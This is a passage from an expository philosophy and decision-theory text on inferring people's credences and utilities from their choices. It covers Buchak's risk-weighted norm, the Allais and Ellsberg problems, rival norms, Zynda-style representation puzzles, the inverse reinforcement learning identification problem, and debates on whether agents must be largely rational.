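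Buchak accepts that a complete account of behaviour needs both a norm and a list of the ways people systematically fall short of it. She treats weighting outcomes by rank as part of the norm and shifting reference points as one of the failures. Her empirical reason is that people often stand by the Allais choices after hearing the argument against them, but more readily give up other violations of expected utility, such as cyclic preferences.

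Some Allais choices may also belong on the list. James Joyce argues that they could result from overvaluing losses and letting the description of a problem change what counts as a loss. A guaranteed million can feel like something you already own, so ending up with nothing after choosing L₃ feels like losing it. Buchak agrees that these tendencies are irrational and that they could produce the choices. She cites a small 2003 study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices about health outcomes. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two gave reasons that suggested weighting by rank, two gave reasons that suggested an unstable view of the outcomes, and three gave a mix of both.

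Seven people are too few to show how common each explanation is, but the interpreter could misread any one of them. If he fits a risk function to someone whose choices come from a shifting reference point, he will record her mistake as an attitude to risk. He can't detect this error from her choices, because they obey the norm.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested which reasoning people accept as well as what they choose. He gave them the Allais problem and then asked them to pick the more logical of two prepared arguments. Buchak reports that in the first experiment 40% made the choices that violate expected utility, while 80% picked the argument for those choices. In the second, about the same share made the choices but only 50% picked the argument. So at least some people who obeyed expected utility preferred the argument for violating it, and how many did so probably depended on how the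 experimenter presented the problem.

Ellsberg's urn is harder to handle this way. If someone doesn't care whether a prize is on black or on yellow, her counterpart under Buchak's norm gives red, black and yellow a credence of 1/3 each, and is indifferent between the bets in each pair. Her preference for known odds then counts as a lapse, but many people stand by that preference when they think it over. The new norm was supposed to let us avoid dismissing the Allais choices, and dismissing this preference is just as awkward.

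### The rest of a person's prospects

So far, the final outcomes have been sums of money. But whether a person wins a million dollars or nothing, their life may still go well or badly afterwards, depending on events such as an illness or a ruinous lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's norm no longer fits the Allais choices once the outcomes include how the rest of the person's life goes.

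Expected utility theory lets us replace all the ways a life with a million dollars might go with their average, without changing the value of the gamble. Under Buchak's norm, this kind of replacement can change the value. Thoma and Weisberg take a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², it is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. But if we treat the two lower outcomes as a gamble of their own, worth 1/4, and replace them with that value, the whole gamble is worth 1/4 + 1/9 × 7/4 = 4/9. Buchak answers that one must apply the norm to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on anything further. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses a related complaint by Rachael Briggs, that people who follow the norm lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions.

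Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives. The curves centre on Buchak's utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| | L₄ | L₃ | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money as the final outcome | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.02 | 0.0121 |
| Bell curves of possible lives | 0.887 | 0.900 | −0.073 | −0.079 |

L₃ now beats L₄, so the norm recommends the gamble in both pairs, as expected utility does with the same utilities. The million was attractive because it was certain, and no outcome in the second row is certain.

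Assuming more caution doesn't help. Thoma and Weisberg tried powers of p from 1 to 10, and none gave both Allais choices, because as the power rises, L₂ becomes preferable to L₁ before L₄ becomes preferable to L₃. They could recover both choices by narrowing the curves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but the chance that a millionaire's life turns out no better than the life she expected without the money is then less than 1 in 10²³. With a standard deviation of 0.19, the power has to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and it would be strange if such a common pair of choices depended on so exact an attitude to risk. These powers also imply that people are very cautious. Even with p², a person who values money linearly would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

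The same difficulty arises for Bob's one-dollar coin bet. Suppose that apart from the bet he will end the week with some whole number of dollars from 0 to 999, each equally likely, whatever the coin does. For any sum from $1 to $1,000, being given a dollar would raise his chance of ending up with at least that much by 1 in 1,000, and the coin bet would raise it by 1 in 2,000. The bet is therefore worth almost exactly half a dollar to him, unless r bends very sharply. With his own risk function, he should pay 49.96 cents. If he considers the bet as part of his week, his offer of 10 cents violates the norm that was meant to make sense of it.

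According to Thoma and Weisberg, Buchak herself notes that on some plausible assumptions her norm and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices once the outcomes are complete. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) reaches a related conclusion from a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. With enough background uncertainty, that principle settles many choices that seem to need a stronger theory, though not those that depend on tiny chances of extreme results.

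Buchak gives two replies, the first of which adjusts the model. She thinks that making $5M twice as good as $1M overstates how much most people want it, so she lowers the utility of $5M to 1.3. She also argues that the curves should be skewed. A million dollars probably leads to a very good life, with a small chance of worse ones that shrinks as they get worse, while a life without it is probably fine, with a small chance of being much better. With these changes, r(p) = p² and a curve width of 0.17, she recovers the Allais choices.

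But 0.17 is a scale parameter, not the standard deviation, which is only about 0.106 because skewing a normal distribution makes it narrower. That is close to the 0.1 that Buchak agrees is too small. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it rises to about 1 in 3 million, which is still implausibly low. Buchak admits that all such models are speculative, since we don't know how most people who make the Allais choices think about the money.

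Buchak's second reply is that the choices are a thought experiment. Someone who worries that a million dollars might ruin her hasn't accepted the terms of Allais's question, just as someone who proposes shouting a warning hasn't accepted the terms of the trolley problem. People who explain their choices usually say that L₄ risks nothing, so they seem to treat the money as a final outcome. If they ought to treat it that way, their reasoning is sound and the norm captures it, and if not, they have applied good reasoning to the wrong case. Buchak concludes that either way the norm describes a sensible way of thinking that expected utility leaves out.

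This may be enough to show that the Allais reasoning makes sense, but the revised-norm route also requires a norm close to what people actually do. People face real gambles while the rest of their lives is still uncertain. If they ignore that uncertainty when they shouldn't, an interpreter who infers a risk function from their choices is relying on a mistake they regularly make. He can still infer one, as Neth does, but he is then describing their behaviour instead of assuming that they aim to follow the correct norm.

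One could instead let each person decide how far ahead to look. If Bob treats the dollar as final, it is final for the purposes of this choice. Interpreters already have to work out how people see their options, as with Maurice and his weekend at home. Thoma and Weisberg object that what Bob ought to do would then depend on how much detail he had in mind. He might offer 10 cents when he thinks only about the coin and nearly 50 when he remembers his other uncertain income. That looks very much like a framing effect, which the norm was supposed to rule out.

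### Other norms

An interpreter could use norms other than Buchak's. These norms permit different departures from expected utility and lead the interpreter to attribute different things to the person.

| Norm | Departures it can count as rational | What an interpreter can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Allais and common-ratio choices, caution about small bets considered alone | credences, utilities and a risk function |
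| Weighted-linear utility | the same, and caution that varies with the stakes | credences, utilities and a weight for each outcome |
| Rules for imprecise credences | Ellsberg's choices | utilities and a range of credences |
| Resource rationality | some errors due to difficulty, some noise and framing effects | credences and utilities, if he knows how the person thinks and what it costs her |

Weighted-linear utility, which the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson defend as a norm, attaches extra weight to an outcome itself instead of to its rank. If k(O) is the weight of outcome O, then the value of option A is:

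[p(S₁)·k(O₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₙ)·k(Oₙ)·u(Oₙ)] / [p(S₁)·k(O₁) + … + p(Sₙ)·k(Oₙ)]

Weighted utility is the same as expected utility if every outcome has the same weight. Suppose instead that winning nothing has a weight of 5, the other outcomes have a weight of 1, and $5M has a utility of 1.3. Then L₄ beats L₃ by 1 to 0.981, and L₁ beats L₂ by 0.028 to 0.024. Tuthill and Frechette likewise find that weighted utility, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory can each explain Allais-type choices.

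For Bob to pay 10 cents for his coin bet, winning nothing must have nine times the weight of winning a dollar. On this theory, he should pay 3.6 cents for a one in four chance of the dollar and 25 cents for a three in four chance. With the earlier risk function, he would pay 1 cent and 38 cents instead. The weights can also differ between small and large prizes, so he could be more cautious with his savings than with small change. Buchak's norm doesn't allow this if he values money linearly, because he must then pay $100,000 for an even chance of a million.

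The two norms also disagree about mixtures. Bob is indifferent between 10 cents and the coin bet. Under weighted-linear utility, he should not mind if someone tosses another coin to decide which one he gets. Under Buchak's norm, given his risk function, he values this arrangement at less than 5 cents. Bottomley and Williamson think that a person should be indifferent to mixing two options she likes equally, so they count this valuation against Buchak's norm.

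Neither theory fits Ellsberg's urn, because both give each event a single credence. Buchak describes a separate line of criticism, on which our evidence is often too vague to support an exact credence, so it may be more reasonable to have a range. A range requires a new decision rule, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. Suppose someone's credence in black runs from 1/6 to 1/2, and the prize has utility 1.

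| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: black | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C: red or yellow | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| D: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. But the interpreter can find her range of credences only if he knows how cautious she is about it. Another person, whose credence in black ranged from 0 to 2/3, would value each of the four bets as she does if that person gave three quarters of the weight to the lowest expected utility and one quarter to the highest. When she knows the probabilities, the range shrinks to a single value and both rules become expected utility, so neither allows the Allais choices. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) develops one theory for both problems, which applies whether or not the probabilities are known.

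Resource rationality changes the norm in a different way, by evaluating the procedure a person uses to decide. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths count both the expected utility of the choices the procedure leads to and the time and effort it takes. On the second analyst's figures, the gamble is worth about $48 to Ruth, so she gives up about $8 by taking the $40. If the sums were a tenth as large, she would give up about 80 cents, and working that out might not be worth the trouble. She could reasonably follow a rule of thumb, such as taking the safe option when the two seem close.

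This theory suits departures from expected utility that arise because a choice is difficult. If Oprea is right that people misvalue complicated options because they simplify them, the simplification may be a sensible way to save effort. It may even be sensible to let the way options are described affect what one pays attention to. But an interpreter can infer Ruth's credences and utilities this way only if he knows which procedures she could have used and how much effort each would take her. If he may choose the amounts of effort to fit her behaviour, he can make almost any choice count as rational. The theory is also little help in interpreting someone who has thought at length about the Allais choices and still makes both of them.

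Saving effort isn't a reason to prefer Buchak's norm either. A person with limited time might reasonably consider only the gamble in front of her and ignore the rest of her prospects. Thoma and Weisberg point out that she would then do better to maximize expected utility. Doing so gives the same answer whether or not she includes her other prospects, and when she includes them all, the two norms nearly agree. Applying Buchak's norm to the gamble alone could give a very different answer from applying it to all her prospects.

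Resource rationality also keeps more of expected utility than the other norms do. Ruth's rule of thumb may be the best one for her, but a particular choice it leads to can still have a lower expected utility than the alternative. An analyst who has already done the calculation can tell her so without any effort on her part, and then the advice is the same as on the descriptive route.

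## Why choices alone cannot pick the theory

Suppose an interpreter could observe every choice Ruth would make, with no slips or noise. He would know all her preferences, but he still couldn't tell whether her giving an even chance a weight of 0.42 is a mistake or an attitude to risk. He might not even know what she believes. A representation theorem yields a single credence function only because it assumes the rule that connects credences and utilities to preferences. If the rule can vary, other credences fit the same preferences.

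### Zynda's agent

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version that starts with an expected utility maximizer whose credences are p. A second agent has the same utilities, but her degree of belief in each event is c = 9p + 1, so she gives 1 to impossible events and 10 to certain ones. She also follows a different decision rule. For each event, she multiplies the utility of the outcome by c and subtracts that utility once. She then adds up the results.

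Our walker has a credence of 0.4 in rain, and her three strolls are worth 10, 7 and 0. Her counterpart in Zynda's example believes in rain to degree 4.6 and in no rain to degree 6.4. She values the options like this:

Leave the umbrella: (6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 54

Take the umbrella: (6.4 × 7 − 7) + (4.6 × 7 − 7) = 63

These are nine times the expected utilities of 6 and 7. The same is true of every option, because (9p + 1)·u − u = 9p·u, so the two agents have the same preferences. But the second agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Her degrees of belief in rain and in no rain add up to 11, but her degree of belief that it will either rain or not is only 10.

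Buchak mentions a complication for people who think that beliefs exist independently of preferences. On their view, someone could have inconsistent beliefs and follow a nonstandard decision rule, yet still have consistent preferences. Checking her preferences against the axioms would not reveal the inconsistent beliefs or the nonstandard rule.

One can reply that the second agent has the same beliefs as the first, expressed in different units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this reply by comparing credence to length. We could give each rod a number equal to nine times its length in metres, plus one. To find the number for two rods laid end to end, we would add their numbers and subtract one. This would be inconvenient, but the rods' lengths would be the same. Zynda's agent likewise has an unusual scale and a rule that exactly compensates for it.

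Zynda suggested counting as real only what all such descriptions of a person share, which he took to be her ranking of events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that we could then no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

### Same preferences, different beliefs

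Other examples are harder to dismiss as a change of units. Suppose a second walker obeys the laws of probability but thinks rain is only 20% likely. When it rains, each outcome is worth twice as much to her as to our walker, and when it is dry, three quarters as much.

| | No rain | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0.8 × 7.5 | 0.2 × 0 | 6 |
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 × 5.25 | 0.2 × 14 | 7 |

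The totals match our walker's, and they would match for any other option, so an interpreter could never tell from the two women's choices which of them thinks rain more likely. In general, he can replace the credences p with almost any other probabilities q if he also multiplies the utility of every outcome in state S by p(S)/q(S). Descriptions that fit the same preferences can therefore differ on which events a person thinks more likely.

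Savage's theorem excludes the second walker by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This seems safe for a dollar won on a coin toss, but less plausible for a bet on one's own health. If money matters twice as much to someone when she is ill, and her credence that she will fall ill is 1/3, she will be indifferent between winning $100 if she falls ill and winning it if she stays well. Ramsey's even-odds test would take this indifference to mean that her credence is 1/2.

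A third walker differs from the first in her credences and her attitude to risk. Both walkers distinguish three kinds of weather and assign the same utility to each outcome.

| Event | First walker's credence | Third walker's credence | Third walker's decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drizzle | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Drizzle or storm | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
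| Dry or storm | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Dry or drizzle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first walker maximizes expected utility, while the third follows Buchak's norm, with a risk function that turns the third column into the fourth. They have the same preferences among all acts whose outcomes depend only on the weather.

Bets on a fair lottery with 100 tickets can distinguish the first walker from the third. The first would rather win a prize on 61 of the tickets than on dry weather, and the third would prefer dry weather. But this works only if we assume that their credences obey the laws of probability. Someone else's credence in every event, including a draw from the lottery, could be the square of the first walker's. If that person also had r(c) = √c, the difference would cancel, and no bet would distinguish them from the first walker. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* concludes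 more generally that the usual theorems do not guarantee that p measures a person's confidence.

### One formula with several readings

Buchak's norm and prospect theory are even harder to separate, because for gains they share a formula. Take a gamble with three possible gains, O₁ to O₃ from worst to best, where P₂ is the chance of getting at least O₂ and P₃ is the chance of getting O₃. Prospect theory gives each gain its own weight:

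(1 − w(P₂))·u(O₁) + (w(P₂) − w(P₃))·u(O₂) + w(P₃)·u(O₃)

If we group the terms by w instead, we get

u(O₁) + w(P₂)·(u(O₂) − u(O₁)) + w(P₃)·(u(O₃) − u(O₂))

which is risk-weighted expected utility with w in place of r. No choice among gains could fit one theory and not the other, if they use the same functions.

Choices that depend on whether an outcome counts as a loss could distinguish between the theories, but Buchak treats such choices as lapses from her norm rather than evidence against it.

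Ruth's indifference between $40 and an even chance of $100 has at least five explanations, each with a different source for her caution.

| Explanation | Credence in heads | Utility of $40 | Has Ruth made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money matters less and less to her | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| She distorts the probability | 0.5 | 0.42 | Yes, in what she prefers |
| She has a cautious attitude to risk | 0.5 | 0.42 | No |
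| She values a half chance of $100 at 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.42 | No |
| She believes in heads and in tails to degree 0.42 each | 0.42 | 0.42 | Yes, in what she believes |

The fourth explanation is Stefánsson and Bradley's. More choices could rule out the first, since the trade-off method might show that the utility of $40 is less than halfway between that of nothing and that of $100. The other four would still fit all her choices among gains.

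*Norms and Descriptions* (*Decision Analysis*, 2008) starts from arguments by the philosophers Isaac Levi and Hugh Mellor and concludes that no obvious feature of the theories themselves separates normative decision theories from descriptive ones. People can use the same theory in either way. For example, when Ruth's choice conflicts with a theorist's formula, he should change the formula if he is using it to describe her, but tell her to change her choice if he is using it as a norm.

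So it's unsurprising that we can't tell from the formula whether 0.42 is a distortion, but there may still be an answer. Two theorists who agree about everything Ruth would choose can still disagree about what she has reason to choose, and one of them may be right.

### Separating goals from the procedure that pursues them

Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to infer what someone wants from what she does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann stated it in a very general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as having a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns those goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and the planner that produced it may include biases, limited foresight and bad habits.

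If an observer knows nothing about how a person's beliefs and desires lead to choices, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Suppose Ruth always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Someone with the same beliefs but exactly opposite desires, who always took the option that was worst by her own desires, would make the same choices in every situation. Observing more behaviour therefore wouldn't distinguish them.

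A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- she has no goals, and her planner just produces the behaviour;
- she is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment;
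- she is perfectly irrational, and her only goal is to avoid doing what she does.

A few extra lines of code can turn a program that produces her behaviour into any of these three explanations. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour, because running the planner on the goals reproduces the behaviour. So all three are nearly as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account of a person's goals and biases is probably more complex, because it must contain information that her behaviour doesn't.

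Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that simplicity does not rule out the absurd explanations. They give a plausibility argument that the true account is more complex. What counts as "a few more lines" also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which sensible explanations were shorter, but they would already have to know which explanations were sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality or values that cannot be learned from behaviour.

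A representation theorem avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Later research in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from demonstrations, shows that even with the planner fixed, much about the goals can remain undetermined when choices have consequences over time.

Suppose we know exactly how a person's choices depend on her rewards, how her actions change the state of the world, and how much she discounts the future, by a factor β for each period. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that her behaviour still determines her rewards only up to a term that depends on the state. Let Φ give each state any number we like. We can add βΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to her reward in every period. Over time, the additions come to

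(βΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)) + β(βΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)) + β²(βΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(S₀), which depends only on where she started. She can't change it, so it gives her no reason to act differently. She would make the same choices whether she loves arriving at the office and hates leaving it or feels nothing either way. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) puts it, behaviour depends only on differences between the available actions. A researcher can get a single answer by adding a convention, such as setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, but then needs a reason to think the convention is true of her.

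A researcher who assumes the wrong planner will still get an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. Ramsey's formula went wrong in the same way when it gave Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads.

Uncertainty about the goals may not matter for prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that rewards inferred from several environments can carry over to new ones without being fully identified, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to beliefs. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given everything an agent might believe about how the world works, without trying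 to identify what the agent does believe. This kind of result could satisfy an analyst who wants to know whether Ruth will take the $40 tomorrow, but an analyst who wants to tell her whether she should take it needs to know which part of the explanation represents her goals.

### What rival theories let us measure

An interpreter can often avoid choosing between theories by asking questions that have the same answer under all of them. Expected utility, Buchak's norm, prospect theory for gains and weighted-linear utility all imply that Ruth should prefer to have the better prize on the likelier event. So if she doesn't care whether the prize is on heads or on tails, all four imply that she thinks them equally likely. The theories can differ about how much a given probability should count, but this doesn't affect the inference, because the interpreter never has to convert a weight into a probability.

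Buchak supports this separation by pointing to theorems that need fewer axioms than expected utility does. In 1987 Itzhak Gilboa derived utilities for people whose decision weights need not come from any probability function. In 1992 Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed how to derive credences for one kind of person who does not maximize expected utility. Buchak concludes that consistency in belief, consistency in desire and consistency in how the two lead to preferences are separate, at least formally, so a person can have one and lack another.

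Equal steps in utility are harder to measure than equal credences. The trade-off method works for expected utility, Buchak's norm and prospect theory because an event's weight stays the same when the prizes change. Under weighted-linear utility, the weight also depends on the prize, so it may not cancel.

Suppose Dana values money linearly and follows weighted-linear utility, with a weight of 5 on winning nothing and a weight of 1 on every other prize. She is indifferent between an even chance of x₁ dollars or nothing and an even chance of $100 or $50. The first gamble is worth x₁/6 dollars to her and the second $75, so x₁ is 450. When $450 replaces the $100 in the next question, her answer is $1,500. An analyst who used the trade-off method would conclude that she values the step from $100 to $450 as much as the step from $450 to $1,500, but the second step is worth three times as much to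 her.

The analyst can detect this by asking the same questions with $10 in place of nothing. Dana's answers are now $140 and $180, which are equally spaced and fit a linear desire for money. The two sets of answers imply different utility curves, so at least one of the method's assumptions must be false for her.

| Measurement | Theories it works for | What could still make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
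| Equal credences, by moving a prize from one event to another | All four | The prize is worth more if one of the events happens |
| Exact credences, by comparing bets with fair lotteries | All four | The same, or she dislikes unknown odds |
| Equal steps in utility, by the trade-off method | All except weighted-linear utility | Her desires change with the reference point |

The interpreter can check for a dislike of unknown odds by asking about both sides of a bet. Suppose Ruth thinks a bet on rain is as good as a bet on five tickets out of ten, and a bet against rain is as good as a bet on three tickets out of ten. Her credences would then be 0.5 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. These don't add up to 1, so the interpreter should not take either number as her credence.

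If Ruth passes these checks, both her analysts can agree that her credence in heads is 0.5, that $40 has a utility of 0.42, and that she gives heads a weight of 0.42, without first agreeing on what she ought to prefer. But they have assumed that she weights events by rank, that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, and that her credences obey the laws of probability. They need evidence for those assumptions beyond the choices they used to measure her attitudes.

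### Evidence beyond choice

The easiest way to learn what Ruth believes is to ask her. If she says the coin is fair, we can probably reject the explanation that her degree of belief is 0.42 in heads and 0.42 in tails. This assumes that she is sincere and means the same by "fair" as we do. A psychologist can usually take that for granted, but Davidson's interpreter could not.

People are less reliable about why they choose things. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. So if Ruth says that she took the $40 because she cares especially about the worst outcome, she may be describing her attitude to risk or inventing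 a sensible reason for an automatic choice. Her explanation would be better evidence if she could use it to predict her own choices among new gambles.

An interpreter can also ask Ruth about strength of preference without mentioning risk, for example whether going from nothing to $40 would be a bigger improvement for her than going from $40 to $100. In a 2007 experiment, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker compared such judgements with utilities derived from risky choices. The two agreed well when the researchers derived the utilities using prospect theory, but not when they used expected utility.

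This is evidence that we should correct for decision weights when we measure utility, and so that 0.42 is a better estimate than 0.5 of the utility of $40 to Ruth. It also somewhat supports the view that utility is more than a summary of preferences among gambles, since people could report something similar without considering a gamble. But this evidence depends on the assumption that people can compare improvements and that these comparisons reflect the same desires that guide their choices. The agreement makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it, because people might use the same rough ideas about money to answer both kinds of question. The agreement also doesn't help us decide whether Ruth's weight is a distortion or an attitude, because her utilities are the same on both explanations.

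Response times are also evidence of strength of preference, since people usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Meacham and Weisberg use this against Zynda's suggestion that only the order of a person's credences is real. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to decide between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. They think this is partly because the gap in your confidence is much larger in the first case. They also appeal to introspection. The gap between your confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow and your confidence that you are Napoleon seems much greater than any gap between two equally far-fetched ideas.

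Response times can also help to separate preferences from noise. In a 2021 paper, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that an observer who knows how long people take to choose can sometimes infer which option they really prefer, without assuming anything about how their errors are distributed. The observer must still assume that people choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. Complicated gambles also take longer to read and evaluate, so the observer should compare only choices of similar difficulty. Even then, both of Ruth's analysts would expect her to hesitate most when the sure amount is close to $40, because she is indifferent there.

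To find out whether she regards the weight of 0.42 as her own attitude, an interpreter could explain it to her and ask whether she wants to keep it, as researchers do in the revision experiments. But he would then be assuming that her second answer is a better guide to what she wants than her first.

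## Whether beliefs and desires must be those that make a person rational

To infer what Ruth believes and wants, an interpreter has to assume something about how her beliefs and desires lead to her choices, and he can't work out what to assume from her choices alone. Some philosophers think he can assume without evidence that she is largely rational, because a state is a belief or a desire only if it belongs to a largely rational mind. If they are right, Buchak's assumption that action aims at the correct norm of rationality may follow from what it is to act. Their critics think that someone much less rational than that can still have beliefs and desires.

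### The argument from what it is to act

The argument has five steps:

1. To act is to do something because of what one believes and wants.
2. A person's states count as beliefs and desires only if they form a largely rational pattern with one another and with what she does.
3. So anyone who acts is largely rational.
4. Being largely rational means coming close to satisfying the correct norm.
5. So an interpreter should attribute to her the beliefs and desires of an ideal counterpart who satisfies that norm.

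The conclusion leaves open which norm is correct. If it is expected utility, the conclusion supports the standard method of interpretation, and if it is Buchak's norm, the revised-norm route. But the argument does exclude the descriptive route, which takes beliefs and desires from a theory that nobody proposes as a norm.

Davidson defended the claim about rational patterns by comparing preferences with lengths. We can measure rods in metres only because *longer than* is transitive. If one rod were longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, no numbers could represent their lengths. Davidson doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a without changing his mind. He concluded that we can attribute a preference to someone only against a background of coherent attitudes, and that to describe people's movements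 as behaviour, we have to find in them "a large degree of rationality and consistency".

In the 1980s Dennett described a way of predicting what people will do, which he called the intentional stance. You treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want given her needs, and expect her to do whatever serves those wants. If our walker has seen the forecast and dislikes getting wet, you expect her to take an umbrella. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. He didn't require perfect reasoning, since he thought a rational method need only work most of the time in the situations where people use it.

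But if predictability is what matters, it is unclear why predictions have to start by assuming that people are rational. Prospect theory predicts choices between gambles better than expected utility does, and it also describes people as wanting things and considering how likely they are. A follower of Dennett could take the descriptive route and say that Ruth's desires are the ones with which prospect theory best predicts her choices.

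Buchak allows for more failure, because she requires only that people who act aim to take the means to their ends. On her account, having this aim is part of acting, just as trying to win is part of playing chess, even when the player blunders.

### How much rationality a believer needs

In 1981 the philosopher Stephen Stich objected to Dennett that we easily attribute beliefs to people who reason badly. One of his examples is a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. Dennett replied that the boy plainly has beliefs, but that there may be no fact about exactly which ones led to the mistake. For example, there may be no fact about whether he thought that 25 minus 12 is 11 or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents.

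This is plausible for a single slip, but some mistakes are regular enough to have a definite explanation. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, discusses an experiment with four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People had to decide which cards to turn over to check that every card with an A had an even number on the back. They should have turned over the A and the 3, since an A behind the 3 would break the rule, but the most common answer was the A alone. Grüne-Yanoff suggests that these people could reason from "this is an A" to "the number must be even" but neglected to reason from "this number is odd" to "the letter can't be an A", which explains their answer without making it rational.

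Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that nobody could meet the ideal standard. Checking whether 138 beliefs are logically consistent by going through every combination of true and false would take longer than the present age of the universe, even if each combination took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. Cherniak proposed that a believer need only make some of the inferences that would be useful to her, remove some of the contradictions in her beliefs, and perform some of the actions that make sense given her beliefs and desires.

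If a person makes only some of the appropriate inferences, Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality doesn't specify which ones. An interpreter who accepts this standard therefore needs some psychology as well to work out what a particular person thinks. The interpreter has to know how that person's memory works and which inferences people find easy.

### Making people intelligible

Grüne-Yanoff argues that to explain an action by someone's reasons, we have to make it intelligible, which is different from making it rational. The interpreter attributes attitudes to the person and needs a general rule that leads from those attitudes to the action. The rule must also exclude some actions, because it can't explain anything if it fits every action.

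Whenever a wishful thinker believes that one thing would lead to another that she dreads, she concludes that the first isn't true. Nobody recommends reasoning this way, but knowing that she does helps us understand why she denies obvious facts. Grüne-Yanoff also describes mothers in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The percentage who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Some mothers may have had good reason to give in to social pressure, but he thinks most simply copied the women around them.

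Such people need not be even approximately rational for us to understand them. Suppose a man always reasons from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". We understand him better than someone who reasons at random because he is more regular. He is no more rational, since, as Grüne-Yanoff points out, no norm ranks this fallacy above reasoning at random.

Davidson could answer that all these mistakes occur against a background of good sense. The people in the card experiment understood the instructions, knew which cards were in front of them, and had a good reason to turn over the A. This seems right, and nobody in these examples is completely irrational. But a person can have that much good sense without coming close to maximizing expected utility.

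The comparison with length doesn't show that someone must pass Davidson's test to have desires, either. Grüne-Yanoff cites a 1972 paper in which Thomas Schwartz showed how choices could depend on preferences that run in a circle. A rule of this kind might let someone choose any of three options in the circle, but never a fourth that she likes less than all of them. No utilities could represent her preferences, so an interpreter couldn't say how strongly she wanted each option, but he could still say that she wanted it and explain why she rejected the fourth. Her desires would be impossible to measure on the usual scale, but it wouldn't follow that she had none. Interpreters also don't need expected utility to measure utilities, since they can use Buchak's norm or prospect theory instead.

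Some defenders argue that evolution must have made people rational, because those with inconsistent preferences would have done worse. Grüne-Yanoff doubts that natural selection always produces the best design. If it did make people rational, he adds, interpreters should treat that as an ordinary fact about human beings, not as a condition for having beliefs.

### Interpreting others as like ourselves

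In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a different starting point, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter assumes that a person's beliefs and desires are connected with one another and with the world much as the interpreter's own are. Under Davidson's principle of charity, as a Lander University guide summarizes it, the interpreter instead looks for logical consistency in what the person thinks and assumes that the person responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would.

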